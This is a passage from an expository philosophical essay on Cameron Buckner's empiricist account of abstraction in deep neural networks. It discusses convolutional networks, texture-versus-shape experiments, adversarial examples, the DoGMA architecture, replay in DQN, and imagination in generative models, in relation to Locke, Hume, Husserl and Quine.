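Using one kernel everywhere greatly reduces the number of weights a layer has to learn. Suppose a layer turns a 28-by-28 image into a 28-by-28 map, with a border of zeros around the image so that the map doesn't shrink. If each of the 784 outputs had its own weight for each of the 784 pixels, the layer would need 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each output had its own weights for just the nine pixels in the 3-by-3 patch centered on it, the layer would need 7,056. One shared kernel needs 9. Real layers use many kernels, but even 64 of them need only 576 weights. This reduction depends on an assumption the designer builds into the network, that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere.

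A deep network repeats the cycle of convolution, rectification and pooling. Kernels in the second round work on the pooled maps from the first, so they can combine a vertical edge and a horizontal edge into a corner, and later kernels can combine corners into shapes. Kernels also cover more of the image in each round. With the sizes used above, a 3-by-3 kernel covers 8 by 8 pixels in the second round and 18 by 18 in the third. At the end, a fully connected layer usually draws the boundaries between the categories.

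Depth can reduce the number of units a network needs to represent a category, though it doesn't make new categories possible in principle. As Buckner acknowledges, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. Buckner's survey article *Deep Learning* explains the advantage of depth with an analysis by Montúfar and colleagues that compares layers to folds in a sheet of paper. A fold brings different parts of the sheet together, so that one cut goes through all of them, and each further fold can double the number of places cut. In a network that takes a single number as input, twenty rectified units in one layer can produce a graph with at most 21 straight pieces, while the same units arranged as ten layers of two can produce a zigzag with more than a thousand. Where a problem has this repetitive structure, a shallow network would need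 vastly more units, and with them more examples and time.

### From the cat's visual cortex to deep learning

The design of convolutional networks began with experiments on cats. In work published in 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex and distinguished two types. *Simple cells* responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. *Complex cells* also preferred a particular angle, but kept responding when the edge moved slightly. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell takes input from several simple cells.

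Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into the Neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that averaged over neighbouring positions. It recognised handwritten digits, but Fukushima had to set it up partly by hand. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on handwritten postal codes. Deeper networks remained hard to train because the error signal tended to vanish or grow out of control as it passed back through the layers. Rectification helped because its slope is always 0 or 1, so it does not keep shrinking the signal. Graphics processors supplied the computing power, and deep networks returned after 2010. A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which tested the labelling of photographs, and this victory made such networks the standard method in computer vision.

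This ancestry encouraged the idea that the networks explain how brains abstract. Later recordings complicated Hubel and Wiesel's account by showing that, although the two types of firing are real, the cells' wiring varies continuously rather than falling into two kinds. A network's detecting and pooling units therefore do not reproduce actual circuits. Buckner replies that a model need not copy every detail. He claims only that networks and mammalian cortex share a generic mechanism, which alternates linear operations that detect features with nonlinear ones that make the detection tolerant. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim because many possible systems fit the description. Buckner allows that another of them may resemble the brain more closely than current convolutional networks do.

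### Locke's triangle as a region

Buckner proposes that the general idea of a triangle is a region in a transformed similarity space. Each point in the region comes from a triangle with definite angles. The region as a whole covers every kind of triangle, but it has no angles and is not itself a triangle.

A region is not a fully determinate image, so Berkeley's argument doesn't apply to it. Buckner also assumes that we cannot observe these regions by introspection. If so, Berkeley's failure to find an abstract idea in his own mind is no evidence against them. Buckner suggests Picasso's *L'Aficionado* (1912) as a rough impression of what a region might look like. Its bullfighting motifs are scattered across the canvas in roughly the right places, but they don't add up to any particular spectator.

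The proposal also avoids the weakness of Locke's method of subtraction, which fails when exemplars have no common part. Two chairs can end up close together after several transformations even if they share no pixel, part or defining feature. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no AI program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and he called the abstraction required "the essence of intelligence". By the time Buckner wrote, convolutional networks were scoring between 50% and 70% on chairs, the hardest of the twenty categories in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs.

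Such results show that a mechanism can distinguish chairs from other things fairly well without a definition of "chair". But it may not be using the features that make something a chair, since some networks rely heavily on texture, and tiny changes to an image can mislead a network.

The charge of circularity against Locke also has a counterpart here. The networks Buckner discusses learned from pictures that people had labelled, so training did not have to work out which exemplars belong together. Adults name things for children, but most of what a child sees comes without a name. DiCarlo and colleagues point out that images can also be grouped by timing, since those that follow each other closely usually come from the same object. A learner that grouped successive views could begin to flatten an object's manifold without any labels, and they cite evidence that the visual cortex uses this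 cue. The cue works well for a single chair seen from different sides, but it helps much less with grouping the dining chair and the beanbag, because we never see one turn into the other.

### Running the transformations in reverse

Buckner answers Hume's problem by noting that each exemplar has a particular location within its category manifold. If the system retains that location, it could in principle undo the transformations one by one, like refolding a sheet of paper along the same creases, and arrive at a picture with a definite size, position and pose. Starting from a different location in the same manifold would yield a different exemplar. This process would not require explicit rules of the kind Kant invoked.

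Reversing the network is difficult because pooling discards information. In the worked example, a pooled row of 3, 0 could have come from a stripe in column 3 or column 4, and no calculation can determine which. After the second round of pooling, the stripe could also have been in column 5. A reversed network must therefore fill in the details that pooling discarded.

Buckner's main evidence that enough information survives is a 2016 experiment by Hong and colleagues. They showed monkeys thousands of images of objects from eight categories, in many positions, sizes and poses and against unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex and from V4, an earlier area in the same chain. Simple weighted sums of activity gave better estimates of position, size and pose in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, although one might expect the later area to represent what an object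 is and to have discarded where it is. A network trained only to categorise objects showed the same pattern, with the best estimates coming from its last hidden layer.

Buckner goes too far when he suggests that a point in a deep layer contains more information about position, size and pose than anyone could recover from the raw input. A layer computes its outputs from the input, so it cannot add information about the scene, as DiCarlo and colleagues stress. Deeper layers instead make the information easier to extract with a simple calculation. This account also explains how one layer can tolerate changes in pose and still record pose. DiCarlo and Cox point out that in a space with many dimensions, one direction can separate Joe's face from Sam's while another shows which way either of them is facing. A unit that identifies Joe needs only the first direction. But position, size and pose are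 just a few numbers, and a picture has thousands of details, so the experiment shows only that the deep layers keep some of what a reversed network would need.

Buckner's example of a network that produces exemplars comes from *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues, 2014). The network was trained to produce a picture of a chair from a code for one of 809 designs, a viewpoint, and settings such as colour and zoom. It generalised beyond its training pictures. When it was given all the views of most chairs but only one view of some others, it generated passable pictures of the missing views, although details such as the shape of an armrest were sometimes wrong. A method that looked up the most similar known chairs and blended their pictures did worse. The network also turned one chair gradually into another, through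 convincing intermediate chairs that nobody had designed.

The network built by Dosovitskiy and colleagues is good evidence that a network can get from an abstract description to particular exemplars, but it was not a classifier run backwards. They inverted the usual architecture, so that small feature maps grew into larger ones, and trained the new network from scratch on descriptions they supplied. Because the network never learned to recognise chairs, it could not show that learning to recognise them also teaches a system to imagine them.

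A technique for imitating painters comes closer. In 2016 Gatys and colleagues took a network trained only to classify photographs and, without changing its weights, adjusted the pixels of a new image until two conditions were met. The network's deep layers had to respond to the image as they did to a photograph of some houses, and the correlations between the network's features had to match those for a Van Gogh painting. The result looked like the houses as Van Gogh might have painted them. Here the knowledge does come from a classifier, but the method searches for an image that would produce the desired responses and does not reverse the layers one at a time. Buckner accepts that some addition of this kind is necessary, and mentions assumptions about likely details, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, and extra layers trained to generate images.

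Even a perfect generator would solve only part of Hume's problem. A network that can draw any triangle on request could produce a counterexample to a false claim about triangles, but something else has to request the right triangle. Buckner's account explains how a mind could have a stock of exemplars without storing each one, which is much of what Hume meant by ideas present "only in power", but not how the mind selects the exemplar relevant to a claim.

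### What vision and image models do now

Machines now routinely find chairs in photographs. General-purpose models describe photographs and answer questions about them, and image generators draw chairs in many styles from written descriptions, including kinds of chair that have never existed. These systems are far stronger evidence that machines can move from exemplars to categories and back than those Buckner could cite in 2018.

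Newer vision networks give less support to Buckner's account of how abstraction happens, in which max-pooling combines responses. Convolutional networks are still widely used, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, but alongside vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which ones to relate, however far apart they are. Many newer convolutional networks have also replaced max-pooling between layers with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. If systems without max-pooling form categories just as well, max-pooling cannot be essential to abstraction. Buckner partly anticipated this by allowing that other operations might combine responses instead. His broader idea, that a network untangles categories through a series of learned transformations, doesn't depend on which operation is used.

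The diffusion model, a common type of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. It creates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps, guided by a description. Like most image generators, it is not a classifier run in reverse, so recognition and generation can be separate skills in a machine, whether or not they are in people.

### How far this kind of abstraction extends

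Buckner therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. One representational format is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation a system must overcome to succeed at them. The choice of tasks matters because rotation is a nuisance when recognizing chairs but not when telling a 6 from a 9. The success requirement matters too, because a network that gave the same output for every image would tolerate all variation without abstracting anything.

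The definition does not mention the senses, and Buckner thinks the mechanism extends beyond them. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. It received the board as symbols rather than a picture. Go players speak of the "influence" or "connection" of a group of stones, and such properties largely stay the same when the pattern is rotated or shifted a little, much as a rotated or shifted image of a cat still shows a cat. Even without searching through future moves, AlphaGo's network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

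According to Buckner's survey, convolutional networks have a special advantage only in handling changes in an object's appearance that form what mathematicians call a group. Roughly, this means that the changes can be combined and undone, as shifts and rotations can. When a table hides half of a chair, no transformation of the image brings the hidden half back. Buckner reports that convolutional networks are no more efficient than other kinds of networks at handling such cases or changes in lighting.

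Number and logical validity are harder still. They fit the definition because they tolerate extreme variation. Ten objects can be counted in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same result, and a valid argument remains valid whatever we substitute for its subject matter. But convolution and pooling work on neighbouring items and absorb small changes, and Buckner finds it unclear how they could be extended to cover every rearrangement. He suspects that a system would need to formulate explicit hypotheses about *all* the cases, which might take further components. He therefore limited his 2018 claim to what he called mid-range categories, such as chairs and patterns on a Go board. AI systems have since proved new theorems, but they rely on much more than convolution and pooling, so their success is compatible with his doubt.

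## Whether what networks learn is really abstraction

A network that labels photographs of cats correctly may have learned the shape that cats share, or only that a certain kind of fur usually goes with the label "cat". Ordinary test photographs cannot show which it has learned, because the cats in them have both the shape and the fur. Experimenters have therefore made pictures that have one without the other, to test what the categories Buckner credits to networks are based on. Some philosophers object on other grounds, arguing that grouping things by similarity is not abstraction, however well a network does it.

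### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique for imitating painters, to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They made 1,280 hybrids from 16 categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each hybrid for 0.3 seconds and then clicked one of 16 category icons, and four convolutional networks classified the same pictures. Among answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's, the share that named the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

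The convolutional design does not force networks to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and retrained ResNet-50 on them. Its shape-bias score rose to 81%. Classifying the original photographs had required little information about shape. A network restricted to windows of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label among its first five guesses for 70% of the original photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

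Buckner defines abstraction relative to a task. In the original photographs, texture helped predict the label, so it was not a nuisance variable. The networks did abstract in this sense, but they were solving an easier problem than their designers thought they had set.

### Better tests of shape

Two teams have since argued that the hybrids exaggerate the contrast with people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the hybrids covers the background as well as the object, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a hybrid contained. They also criticise the score because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and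 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 9 pieces to disrupt overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shapes such as an ear. They removed fine texture with a smoothing filter. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

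| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. But people also did well with nine shuffled pieces, presumably because one piece showing a cat's face is enough to identify the cat, so the first column is weak evidence about overall shape.

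In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether networks recognise overall shape. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which it cannot do from the pieces alone. Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 24%, and a similar one trained on captions scored 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. The best of the 86 models tested came close to human performance.

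Training on repainted pictures hardly improved this score, so a network can stop relying on texture without learning to use the arrangement of parts. The rise from 22% to 81% in the earlier experiment is therefore weaker evidence of human-like shape perception than it seemed.

### How current models compare with people

Shape bias now varies widely with training. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures and found shape-bias scores between 53% and 74% on the original hybrids, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still favour texture and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that learn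 to generate pictures favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks.

Accuracy on distorted pictures has improved even more. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models on pictures with unusual distortions, found that the best models now outperform people. But the models do not fail on the same pictures as people. Their agreement with people about which pictures are hard ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

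Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded image distortions by how hard people find them and compared models' errors with people's at each level. Models trained on both pictures and language matched people most consistently. Convolutional networks matched them fairly well under moderate distortion, but their agreement with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

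The claim that networks can learn categories that tolerate a great deal of nuisance variation is much better supported than it was in 2018. There is less new support for the claim that people form categories in the same way, because networks and people tolerate different distortions and so have probably learned different features.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong, often by altering a picture very slightly. In the best-known case, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change that no person could see. An example designed for one network often fools others, even ones trained on different data. Researchers' initial suspicion that networks had memorised accidental quirks of their training pictures did not explain this.

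Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these examples exploit patterns that really do predict the category. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to a picture $x$. Let $y$ be $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all pictures. In simplified form, a feature is useful if the first of these conditions holds, and robust if the second holds too:

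$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\delta$ is the most damaging change an attacker may make within some small limit. Suppose a faint pixel pattern has an average strength of 0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures. The pattern helps tell cats from dogs, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.02 can reverse it without anyone noticing.

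To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these pictures then classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from ten categories with 63.3% accuracy.

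In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then have called dogs cats in ordinary photographs too. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

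Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that we should not dismiss a predictive pattern just because we cannot see it. He compares the problem to a puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet we expect the next one to be green. Quine's explanation was that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that favours useful properties such as green. Buckner replies that this does not show the properties we overlook are useless. Some birds, for example, see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us.

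A predictive pattern could also be an artefact of the processing. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns:

- Find out which design choices produce which patterns. Engineers traced a checkerboard pattern in generated images to the step size of one operation.
- Check whether very different methods find the same pattern.
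- Intervene on the pattern. If changing it in a chain of amino acids changes how the protein folds, as predicted, it is probably not an artefact.

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is only weak evidence that the second test is passed, because networks with similar operations may share artefacts, just as different cameras all produce lens flares. Intervention is more decisive, but it is unclear what intervening on a faint pattern in pictures of cats would involve.

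A pattern can be real without being abstract. If an invisible change can reverse a feature, the feature tolerates very little variation, so it is a poor example of abstraction by Buckner's own definition wherever such changes can occur.

### What predicting the brain shows

Convolutional networks predict the activity of cells in the visual cortex better than earlier models did, and supporters take this as evidence that networks and brains work alike. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that a network can predict well without sharing the brain's mechanism. A cat's shape and fur appear together in photographs, so a network that detects only fur could predict the firing of cells that respond only to shape. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that vary one feature at a time, as is standard in psychology,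 and argue that networks reproduce few of the findings from such experiments.

In his 2018 paper, Buckner had already said that he expects networks to explain how mammals in general separate categories under natural conditions, not every judgement people make about every image. He compares networks' failures on unnatural images to a theory of grammar failing to predict the mistakes people make when short of oxygen. This is a fair reply to objections based on invisible pixel changes, but it does not answer Bowers. Shape and texture coincide in natural pictures, so testing a theory only on them cannot show which of the two the brain uses. Buckner himself cites a study in which rhesus monkeys' performance predicted people's performance on individual pictures better than networks' did.

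*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) offers another reply, which is that the training is at fault. The results for ResNet-50 give this some support, since better training alone raised its figure for disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%. However, a network that performs better is not always a better model of the brain, a point made in the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). For example, a network that surpasses people on distorted pictures has become less like them in that respect.

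### Similar in what respect?

Even a network that made exactly the errors people make would face an objection that Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, raised against the British empiricists in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). It can be put in three steps:

1. Things are never simply similar. They are similar in some respect, as a tomato and a fire engine are similar in colour.
2. To group things by a similarity, the mind must pick out the respect, which is already something general.
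3. If we explain the respect as a further similarity, between this red and that red, then that similarity needs a respect of its own, and so on without end.

The theory therefore either presupposes a general idea or never produces one. Convolutional networks seem an especially clear case, because they group pictures by their distance in a similarity space, and distance depends on which dimensions the space has.

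The second step is doubtful if picking out a respect means having an idea of it. Scales compare two stones by weight without any idea of weight. Similarly, a network's trained parameters determine the respects in which it compares pictures. The network needs no prior idea of those respects, so the regress ends in a mechanism.

This explains how a network sorts, but not what makes its sorting right or wrong. If it groups a beanbag with the cushions, that is a mistake only by some outside standard, which the labels provide in supervised training. Buckner says he is explaining only subjective ways of grouping things, not concepts in the stricter sense that requires shared standards of correctness.

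The experiments on texture show that labels supply only part of the category. ResNet-50 had the same labels for the original and the repainted photographs, but it came to rely on texture much less when trained on the repainted ones. Labels determine which training pictures go together, but the network has to find what they have in common from the pictures themselves, guided by its inductive biases.

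Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the data themselves, so it needs no labels. DINOv2, a vision transformer, learns partly by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Doshi and colleagues measured how close together such networks place different pictures. The versions of DINOv2 that did better on the anagrams placed two wolves made of different pieces closer together, and were less affected by whether a wolf and an elephant were made of the same pieces. The anagram scores depended on a classifier trained with labels, but the distances came from DINOv2 itself. A network can therefore learn something like the category *wolf* without being given it.

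The training signal still partly determines the respect in which images count as similar. Engineers require different crops of an image to match, which makes position and size matter little. Photographers help by usually putting one object in the middle of the picture, so different crops tend to show the same object. These choices are much less specific than a category, since they apply equally to wolves and teapots. But closeness in the network's learned space comes in degrees. The same space may group wolves with wolves, wolves with dogs, and dogs with other animals, and nothing in it marks which of these groups a word refers to. Matching crops, like grouping successive views, also does little to group the beanbag with the dining chair, which are alike mainly in how people use them.

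### The same cat or another one

Quine's work suggests a further objection. He held that a child who says "apple" whenever there is apple in view is not yet talking about objects, and won't be until she has mastered expressions of identity and quantification such as "the same apple", "another apple" and "every apple". A network that only classifies pictures has nothing that corresponds to these expressions. On this view, it registers that there is something cat-like in the picture but does not represent a cat.

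Similarity alone is not enough to determine whether we have one object or two. Two new mugs from the same factory may look exactly alike, while one mug looks different after years of use. A similarity space would put the two new mugs at the same point, and the old and new states of the single mug at different points.

The objection is right about pure classifiers, but many networks do more than classify. Object detectors draw a separate box around each cat, and general-purpose models answer questions about how many cats there are. They learn to do this from training targets other than category labels. An empiricist can accept that transformational abstraction needs to be combined with other components and still deny that those components contain innate concepts.

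Quine's standard may also be too demanding. If the infants who watched the swinging screen really expected the hidden block to be there, they were keeping track of an object long before they could say "the same". That ability requires some way of following a thing through time, but not words. Training on video at least gives a network evidence of whether two similar images show one cat or two, which unconnected photographs do not.

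## Memory, imagination and attention as parts of a network

Locke and Hume had to explain how people recognise cats and chairs, but also how they remember particular events, picture things they have never seen, and concentrate on one thing at the expense of others. The empiricists attributed these further abilities to innate faculties. Buckner argues that AI researchers have been supplying the mechanisms, often by adding a component to a network that fills the role a philosopher gave to memory, imagination or attention.

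### What the DoGMA proposes

DoGMA stands for Domain-General Modular Architecture. In Buckner's proposal, a mind has no innate ideas and gets its knowledge of each domain from experience, through several general faculties working together. He lists perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection and sympathy. Engineers would build each faculty as a partly independent network with its own wiring or way of learning. Buckner chose the acronym to warn empiricists to keep the DoGMA only while the evidence supports it.

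Fodor, who made the word "module" famous, used it for systems that each handle a single domain and have little access to information from the rest of the mind. Buckner uses it for general systems that are open to such information. Each of his modules performs a distinctive operation and shares more information internally than with its neighbours, but it need not occupy its own region of the brain.

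Buckner also revises the Copy Principle, which can suggest that the mind merely duplicates what it senses. His Transformation Principle holds that simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". Convolution and pooling are transformations of this kind. The revision allows a faculty to transform its input extensively, as long as it does not start out with operations designed for a particular subject, such as faces or tribes.

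### Did Hume cheat?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind. They started from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. To explain this, they argued, thoughts must have parts, and the mind must have operations that respond to how those parts are arranged. Association only changes how likely one idea is to follow another, so it can't do this. Hume did give ideas parts, since a picture of a horse contains pictures of its legs and head. But with association alone he would have had "the can but not the opener", meaning parts without any way to operate on them. He therefore relied on the imagination, which can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn into a unicorn. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that Hume "cheated", because an associationist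 has "no right to active mental faculties".

Buckner replies that the Copy Principle restricts only ideas, not the power to combine horse and horn. Demeter (2021), in *Fodor's guide to the Humean mind*, adds that Hume never attributed all of the mind's operations to association, writing only that they depend on it "in a great measure". On Demeter's reading, Hume studied faculties as an anatomist studies organs, inferring what they are from what they do. By 2003 Fodor himself had come to accept that Hume could not do without faculties, and in 2008 he wrote that "blank slates learn nothing".

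Demeter's defence creates a difficulty for empiricists. He points to a passage in which Hume compares impressions to colours, which can blend until nothing separate remains, and ideas to solid bodies, which keep their boundaries when joined. If so, the mind must add structure when it turns an impression into an idea, and Demeter concludes that for Hume not all mental content comes from experience. Buckner treats this reading as favourable to the DoGMA. His Transformation Principle can accommodate it, but only because "derived from experience by a transformation" is a weaker condition than "copied from experience".

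So Hume was consistent, but a neural network helps him only if it does the imagination's work without innate concepts.

### Memory

Locke called memory the storehouse of our ideas. He described it as a power to revive a perception along with the awareness of having had it before, and compared memories to pictures in fading colours, which vanish unless refreshed. Six centuries earlier, the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina, known in Latin as Avicenna, had worked out a more detailed scheme of five internal senses in *Ash-Shifā'* ("The Healing"). One combines input from the eyes, ears and other organs into a single object, and another, as the Encyclopaedia Iranica explains, keeps the image once the object has gone. A third rearranges images. A fourth, the estimative sense, detects meanings that no outer sense can, such as the danger a sheep finds in a wolf. The fifth, memory proper, stores these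 meanings.

Buckner values the scheme because information passes through stages that make it increasingly abstract. But the sheep is an awkward example for an empiricist, because Ibn Sina thought that sheep fear wolves by natural instinct, even if they have never seen one.

Neural networks need something like Locke's refreshing because of a defect called catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns a new task, it may lose an old one, because both use the same weights. For example, a single unit with two weights of 0.5 is right on case A, where the inputs are 1 and 1 and the target is 1. If it is then trained only on case B, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 0, the first weight falls to 0 and the second doesn't change, because its input is zero. The unit now gets B right, but its answer to A has dropped to 0.5. This loss was avoidable, because weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy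 both cases. If training alternates between A and B and corrects each error in full, the error on A halves with every round and the weights approach that solution.

Replaying old experiences provides the alternation. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland argue that intelligent agents need two learning systems, which mammals have in the neocortex and the hippocampus. The neocortex gradually extracts general structure, while the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences and later replays them. Replay can also give more weight to experiences that matter for the animal's goals, so learning doesn't depend only on how often things happened.

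DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, put replay to work in 2015. Boyle (2024), in *Experience replay algorithms and the function of episodic memory*, examines it as a model of episodic memory, our memory for particular past events. After each action DQN stores a record with four entries: the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ (the change in the score), and the situation $s'$ that followed. A situation consists of the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the actions taken between them. DQN then draws random batches from this store and uses them to improve its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward an action will bring. The correction depends on the gap

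$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose DQN had estimated an action at 5. The action earned 1 point, and the best option in the next situation has an estimated value of 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so training raises the estimate.

Random replay lets DQN learn from each event many times and breaks up long runs of nearly identical screens. DQN beat the best earlier program in 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in more than half of the 49. When its designers switched replay off, performance fell sharply, in some games by a factor of ten.

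Boyle sees a real similarity between DQN's records and our memories of events, since both tie together how things were arranged, the order in which they happened and what the agent did. The results also suggest an answer to the old puzzle of why anyone should store the details of a breakfast that will never be repeated. Those details can later be used to learn something general. A machine makes a good test case because an experimenter can remove replay alone, whereas brain damage in people is rarely so selective.

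DQN's memory differs considerably from human memory. People partly reconstruct their memories, get details wrong and keep some memories for life. DQN's records never change, and the oldest are deleted first. DQN also uses them only for training, not for choosing moves. Later programs are closer to human memory in some ways. Prioritised replay trains more often on surprising events, those with a large $\delta$, and learns faster. The Episodic Controller looks up similar past situations before it acts and repeats the actions that led to high rewards, which helps most when it has little experience of a task.

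Boyle and Blomkvist (2024) make a sharper objection in *Elements of episodic memory*. Replay prevents catastrophic forgetting just as well when the stored items are isolated pictures that belong to no sequence. Its success therefore supports interleaving old and new data, and has little to do with remembering events. A network may not even need to store what it replays. UMass Amherst's *The Brain's Memory Abilities Inspire AI Experts* describes a method by Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias in which a network is protected from forgetting by replaying material it generates itself, so its memory depends on a capacity that Hume would have assigned to the imagination.

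Agents based on language models mostly remember by keeping text. The current session stays in the model's context, which is the text it can process at once. When the context fills up, the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary, or the model may write notes to files that it can search later. Similarly, *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) proposes that people repeatedly summarise and compress old memories to make room for new input. But most language-model agents have fixed weights. An agent that reads its note about a mistake may avoid repeating it, but the lesson does not become part of its general skill, as it would for a person whose neocortex had absorbed it. These agents avoid catastrophic forgetting largely because they do not do the kind of learning that causes it. Titans, a design that Google researchers presented in 2025, does adjust the weights of a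 small memory network while it reads, and adjusts them more when the text is surprising.

### Imagination

Hume used "imagination" for two powers, which Demeter, following Fodor, calls narrow and broad. Narrow imagination rearranges ideas at will to form new ones, such as winged horses and fiery dragons. Broad imagination includes association, which leads us to expect nourishment when we see bread. Machines now have counterparts of both, which engineers developed largely separately.

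In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* (2022), Buckner relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs) for the narrow power. A GAN consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. One turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the other learns to distinguish such pictures from photographs. The list of numbers is a position in a latent space. Moving in one direction through this space may rotate the object in the picture, and adding and subtracting positions can combine features. In 2015, Alec Radford and colleagues took the position for a man with glasses, subtracted the position for a man without glasses, and added the position for a woman without glasses. The resulting position produced a picture of a woman with glasses.

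Buckner gave an early text-to-image program Hume's examples, including the New Jerusalem with its streets of gold. The pictures were dreamlike but recognisable. He concluded that a network can combine ideas into new ones without magic or innate knowledge of any domain.

Fusing features is not enough for thoughts in which arrangement matters. Addition gives the same total in any order, so a system that only added positions for "dog", "bites" and "man" could not tell a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this difficulty about John and the girl, and the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) attacks Buckner on the same point. Much of its evidence concerns CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a caption and that several image generators have used to interpret requests. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, CLIP matched pictures to phrases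 such as "red cube" more than 92% of the time. Its accuracy was 31% on new combinations of two coloured objects and zero on new combinations involving relations such as "cube behind cylinder". Conwell and Ullman asked people to judge 1,350 pictures made by the generator DALL-E 2, and people judged that the picture matched the request only 22% of the time. The generator did well with a child touching a bowl but poorly with a monkey touching an iguana, which suggests that it relied on familiar scenes.

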